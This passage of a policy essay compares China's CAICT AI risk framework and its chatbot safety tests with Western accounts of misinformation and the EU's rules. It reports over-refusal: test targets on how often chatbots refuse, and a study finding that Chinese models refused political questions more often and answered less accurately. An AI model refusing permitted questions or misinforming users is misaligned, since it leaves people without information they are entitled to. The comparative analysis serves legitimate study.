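The provider must then meet numerical targets, either by testing the service itself or by hiring someone else to do so:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
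| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The test questions deliberately probe the risks, so everyday answers would not necessarily break the rules at the same rate. The limit on refusals stops a chatbot from passing by avoiding every question about China's politics or history. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system and culture. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

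The list is much stricter about forbidden content than about ordinary mistakes. A general chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong does not clearly fall under any of the 31 risks, because the accuracy risks apply to specialised services. Forbidden content may also be easier to detect automatically. In its 2019 data paper, CAICT reported that its own system recognised material such as pornography and terrorist content with over 97% accuracy, while Alibaba's rumour detector reached 81% in certain settings. The tests differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but checking a claim does require knowledge beyond the text itself.

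Pan and Xu (2026), in *PNAS Nexus*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Some of the models predate the 2024 tests, so the tests cannot explain all of the difference. Even so, a chatbot can avoid prohibited content and still misinform its users. Guo Jianan's (2026) Chinese study of generative AI's content risks lists both false information and the hidden exercise of power through a model's output as dangers.

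## How the category differs from Western accounts of misinformation

Western researchers who study misinformation usually start by asking whether a claim is false and whether the person spreading it knows that. CAICT's definition of information security risk includes neither question. China's tests for chatbots are also stricter about forbidden answers than about wrong ones.

### Information disorder

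Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote *Information Disorder* for the Council of Europe in September 2017, a year before the white paper. They wanted to replace the term "fake news", which politicians were using to attack news outlets. Their scheme sorts content by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm:

- Misinformation is false, but the person sharing it means no harm.
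- Disinformation is false, and the person sharing it knows this and means harm.
- Malinformation is genuine, but someone shares it to cause harm, often by making private material public.

The 2017 French presidential election had an example of each. A fake copy of a Belgian newspaper's website carried a claim that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron (disinformation). After a shooting in Paris, people passed on a false rumour that a second police officer had died (misinformation). Just before the final vote, someone leaked emails from Macron's campaign (malinformation).

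Wardle (2023) later rejected the scheme in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, calling it "overly simple" and no longer useful. Her counterexample is Lynda, a fictional anti-vaccine activist who watches regulatory hearings, reads the leaflets that come with vaccines and posts accurate extracts without their context. Lynda sincerely wants to warn people, but the extracts together support a false story.

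This brings Wardle a little closer to CAICT, since she no longer judges whether a single post does harm by its accuracy alone. But her remedies are very different. She wants institutions to listen to communities, support local information services and teach people to check sources, and she criticises funders for concentrating on how to remove bad posts.

### Political security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published seven months before the white paper, covers much of the same technology. It divides threats into digital, physical and political security, the last of which concerns the use of AI for surveillance, persuasion and deception. Among other things, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to be used to target messages at the most susceptible people, and convincing forgeries to make real evidence easier to deny.

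*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considers only deliberate attempts to undermine someone's security. It therefore excludes unemployment, which CAICT counts as a societal risk, and information cocoons that nobody set out to create.

They also count governments among the possible attackers. They say AI could help an authoritarian state identify opposition leaders, watch citizens cheaply and filter what they read, and they name China as a state that deliberately shapes political discussion. Companies in democracies have similar tools, and they mention an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of more than half a million users to change the emotional content of their posts.

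Chinese researchers knew this work. According to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Chinese government reports on AI frequently cite American security think tanks. In a 2020 article on AI risk, Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences summarised both CAICT's six risks and the report by Brundage and colleagues. Wang listed the report's concerns about surveillance, persuasion and deception, but left out its warning that these are greatest in authoritarian states. Wang then cited the report under the heading "ideology-shaping risk", with Cambridge Analytica and Islamic State as examples. Wang's account presents companies, terrorists and foreign powers as the manipulators and omits a government's control over its own citizens.

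### The European Union's two laws

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU. The act's recitals, published by the Council of the EU, group the risks into four categories:

- The spread of illegal content.
- Harm to fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom of expression.
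- Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security.
- Harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

Companies must examine their recommendation and advertising systems. Under the recitals, they should also consider information that is "not illegal" but contributes to these risks, including disinformation. Possible responses include changing the criteria for recommendations and making authoritative sources more visible. Companies must give particular weight to freedom of expression when choosing among these responses. They must also undergo independent audits and offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling.

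The EU AI Act deals with fabricated content through labels. Providers must mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable way, and people who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), although the EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão notes that providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

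Intent does not matter in this category, unlike in Wardle and Derakhshan's scheme. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require a label on a realistic imitation of a person even if nobody meant to deceive.

### Three cases under each scheme

Applying each scheme to the same three examples shows how they differ. In the first, a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money. In the second, someone posts a deepfake of a candidate admitting to bribery. In the third, a recommendation system spreads an accurate report of a disease outbreak that officials have ordered people not to discuss. The original documents do not cover these cases, so the classifications below are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

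| Scheme | Cloned voice | Deepfake of a candidate | True but prohibited report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's 2018 white paper | Information security risk | Information security risk; national security risk for the political effects | Probably information security risk, and national security risk if it affects public opinion |
| Wardle and Derakhshan | Disinformation | Disinformation from its maker, misinformation from people who believe and share it | No disorder, unless someone shares it to cause harm |
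| Brundage and colleagues | Digital security threat | Political security threat | No threat, but using AI to suppress it could be one |
| Digital Services Act | Outside the act if it is an ordinary phone call | Systemic risk to elections | Systemic risk only if it is illegal or causes one of the listed harms; removing it could harm free expression |
| AI Act | The provider must mark the audio | The provider must mark it; a professional user must also disclose it | No labelling duty if a person wrote it |

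The schemes differ on the disease report, though all of them can treat the deepfake as a problem and nobody defends the phone call. CAICT's test is whether information is harmful (不良), which can be decided under official rules without checking whether the information is true. Under the Western schemes, a true report can still cause trouble, but official disapproval alone does not make it a risk.

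Something similar happened in Wuhan, without a recommendation system. On 30 December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates on WeChat about several cases of SARS. The disease was a new one caused by a related virus, but the warning was sound. Police reprimanded Li for making untrue statements. In January 2020 China's Supreme People's Court published an article conceding that the public might have been better off believing such "rumours", because people would have worn masks and avoided the market. Police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died from COVID-19.

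Research on Chinese censorship also suggests that censors do not remove posts mainly for being false. For a 2013 article in the *American Political Science Review*, King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites and checked which ones later disappeared. Criticism of the government often survived. Censors were more likely to remove posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

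### Where Western rules come close

Europe also restricts some content without checking whether each item is false. In March 2022 the EU suspended the broadcasts of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, including any accurate reports. The EU justified the ban partly as protecting public order and security, which is close to CAICT's reasoning. RT France was able to challenge the ban before an EU court, which upheld it that July.

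The Digital Services Act is also vague. It does not define "civic discourse", so a cautious company might suppress lawful political posts to avoid trouble with regulators. The UK government faced the same objection to its Online Safety Bill, and in November 2022 it dropped the duties on content "legal but harmful" to adults. The final law instead made it an offence to knowingly send a false message intending to cause non-trivial harm.

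European enforcement has so far been narrower than the wording allows. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. American officials nevertheless called the fine censorship.

CAICT's framework and the Digital Services Act also differ in whom they protect. The framework mainly covers risks to cyberspace, society and the state, and attributes them to immature technology, careless companies and malicious users. CAICT's 2019 data paper adds hostile forces at home and abroad. The Chinese government appears as the regulator, never as a possible source of the risk. The Digital Services Act also protects public security, but it lists users' rights too, which platforms can violate by removing too much content.

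### AI as a censor

The white paper recommends AI as part of the remedy. In DigiChina's translation, AI would help people quickly review large volumes of "harmful network content". It would also strengthen national monitoring of online public opinion, to improve "social governance" and protect national security.

The 2019 data paper from CAICT gives figures for content review, but none for opinion monitoring:

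| System | Reported result |
|---|---|
| CAICT's detector of pornography, terrorism and violence | Over 97% accuracy, at 110 times the speed of traditional methods |
| Alibaba's rumour detector | 81% accuracy in certain settings |
| UK Home Office's detector of terrorist propaganda | 99.995% accuracy |

The paper does not report how often each system flags permitted posts, which matters a great deal when most posts are permitted. If 10,000 posts in a million are prohibited, and a filter judges both prohibited and permitted posts correctly 97% of the time, it would catch 9,700 prohibited posts and wrongly flag 29,700 permitted ones. About three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes, and it would be less accurate overall than a filter that flagged nothing, which would be right 99% of the time.

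When the British Home Office announced its tool in February 2018, it said the tool detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda and would send only about 50 of a million randomly chosen videos for extra human review. CAICT quoted the tool's accuracy figure but not its detection rate.

The white paper also leaves out who decides the right answer. CAICT trained its detector on its own library of samples, so its accuracy measures agreement with the people who labelled them. Alibaba's system compares news with an "authoritative" knowledge base and analyses user profiles. It could easily classify an early warning like Li's as a rumour because the authorities had not confirmed it.

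CAICT bases its case for review partly on the volume of harmful content. Its data paper reports that Baidu dealt with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, of which 51% were pornography and 17% gambling. The case also rests on the fear that forged videos could cause unrest, and the paper notes that American legislators were considering action against deepfakes before the 2020 election.

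These are good reasons for using software against fraud or terrorist propaganda, as Western platforms also do, but much weaker reasons for monitoring public opinion. The translated definition of public opinion monitoring is not limited to false or illegal content, so it could cover any opinion that officials want to track. Review by software also makes censorship cheaper, whether or not the rule it enforces is a good one.

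### The 2019 symposium

The eight experts in DigiChina's symposium disagreed about how much the framework was a cover for political control. Elsa Kania warned that China interprets "harmful" content broadly and that "social governance" often involves coercion. Rui Zhong expected Chinese authorities to follow the paper with detailed content guidelines for public-facing AI. The tests for chatbots that appeared in 2024 support that prediction.

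Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a cybersecurity fellow at New America, argued that the framework mostly avoided privacy and individual rights, and that its plans for monitoring public opinion eroded privacy further. This criticism was partly unfair, because the translated recommendations call for a personal information law that draws on the EU's data protection rules and prevents excessive use of personal data. But the recommendations mainly cover companies' use of data and propose no comparable limits on state monitoring.

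Justin Sherman, also of New America, thought the paper disproved the claim that China has no regard for AI ethics. He saw shared interests on problems such as biased training data, but warned that governments can use international standards as cover for censorship. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, was the most positive. She called the framework useful because it included threats to society that national authorities often neglect.

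The other contributors were less concerned with content. Paul Triolo and Charlotte Stix noted that China lacked truly independent organisations to join the debate, so the government would always be involved, which would make international agreement harder. Jacqueline Musiitwa of New America wrote that discussion in Africa focused more on AI's value for development than on its security.

### The dispute at the United Nations

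Sherman's example of standards used as cover for censorship was the code of conduct China proposed at the UN. The proposal was part of a dispute that began in 1998, when Russia brought "information security" before the General Assembly. The United States and its allies preferred to discuss "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data, because they feared that a treaty on information security would let governments treat speech as a weapon.

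The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes China and Russia, adopted the broad meaning in a 2009 agreement. The agreement's list of threats includes information harmful to other countries' political and economic systems or to their "spiritual, moral and cultural" life, whether or not it is false.

In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed their code of conduct to the UN. It would have committed countries to curbing information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. Six members of the bloc submitted a softer version in 2015. It replaced the clause about curbing destabilising information with one about incitement to ethnic, racial or religious hatred, but it still included a request that states not use information technology to destabilise each other. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

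China and Russia had a reasonable point about foreign interference, and Western governments took it more seriously after Russia's operations around the 2016 US election. The EU's diplomatic service now tracks "foreign information manipulation and interference", which it defines as a pattern of manipulative, coordinated and mostly legal behaviour. This definition does not require the content to be false either. The remaining dispute is mainly about what governments may do to their own citizens' speech in response.

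### Current classifications

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. Earlier that year, the committee had replaced "information security" in its name with "cybersecurity". The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and it splits what CAICT had called information security risk between two headings. Cyberspace risks include harmful output, unlabelled synthetic content and forgeries that defeat identity checks. "Cognitive risks" include information cocoons and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", such as fake news and social media bots that shape public values.

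This is clearer than the 2018 definition because it names the harms and treats recommendation separately. It also groups influence on public opinion, which CAICT had put under national security, with information cocoons. But the framework still lists threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content. Version 2.0, from September 2025, keeps the concern with content but puts more emphasis on dangers such as humans losing control of AI and users becoming emotionally dependent on it.

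The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes criminal uses of AI-generated content, where the report places fraud with cloned voices, and influence and manipulation, where political deepfakes fit best. The report also weighs the evidence for each risk, and concludes that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments but that documented real-world use for manipulation is not yet widespread.

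China was among the more than 30 countries that nominated advisers for the international report, and its own framework now also includes loss of control as a concern. The two documents differ more in how they treat content. The international report has no category for information that is true but officially undesirable, so it would not count an accurate account of a disease outbreak as an AI risk just because a government had banned it.
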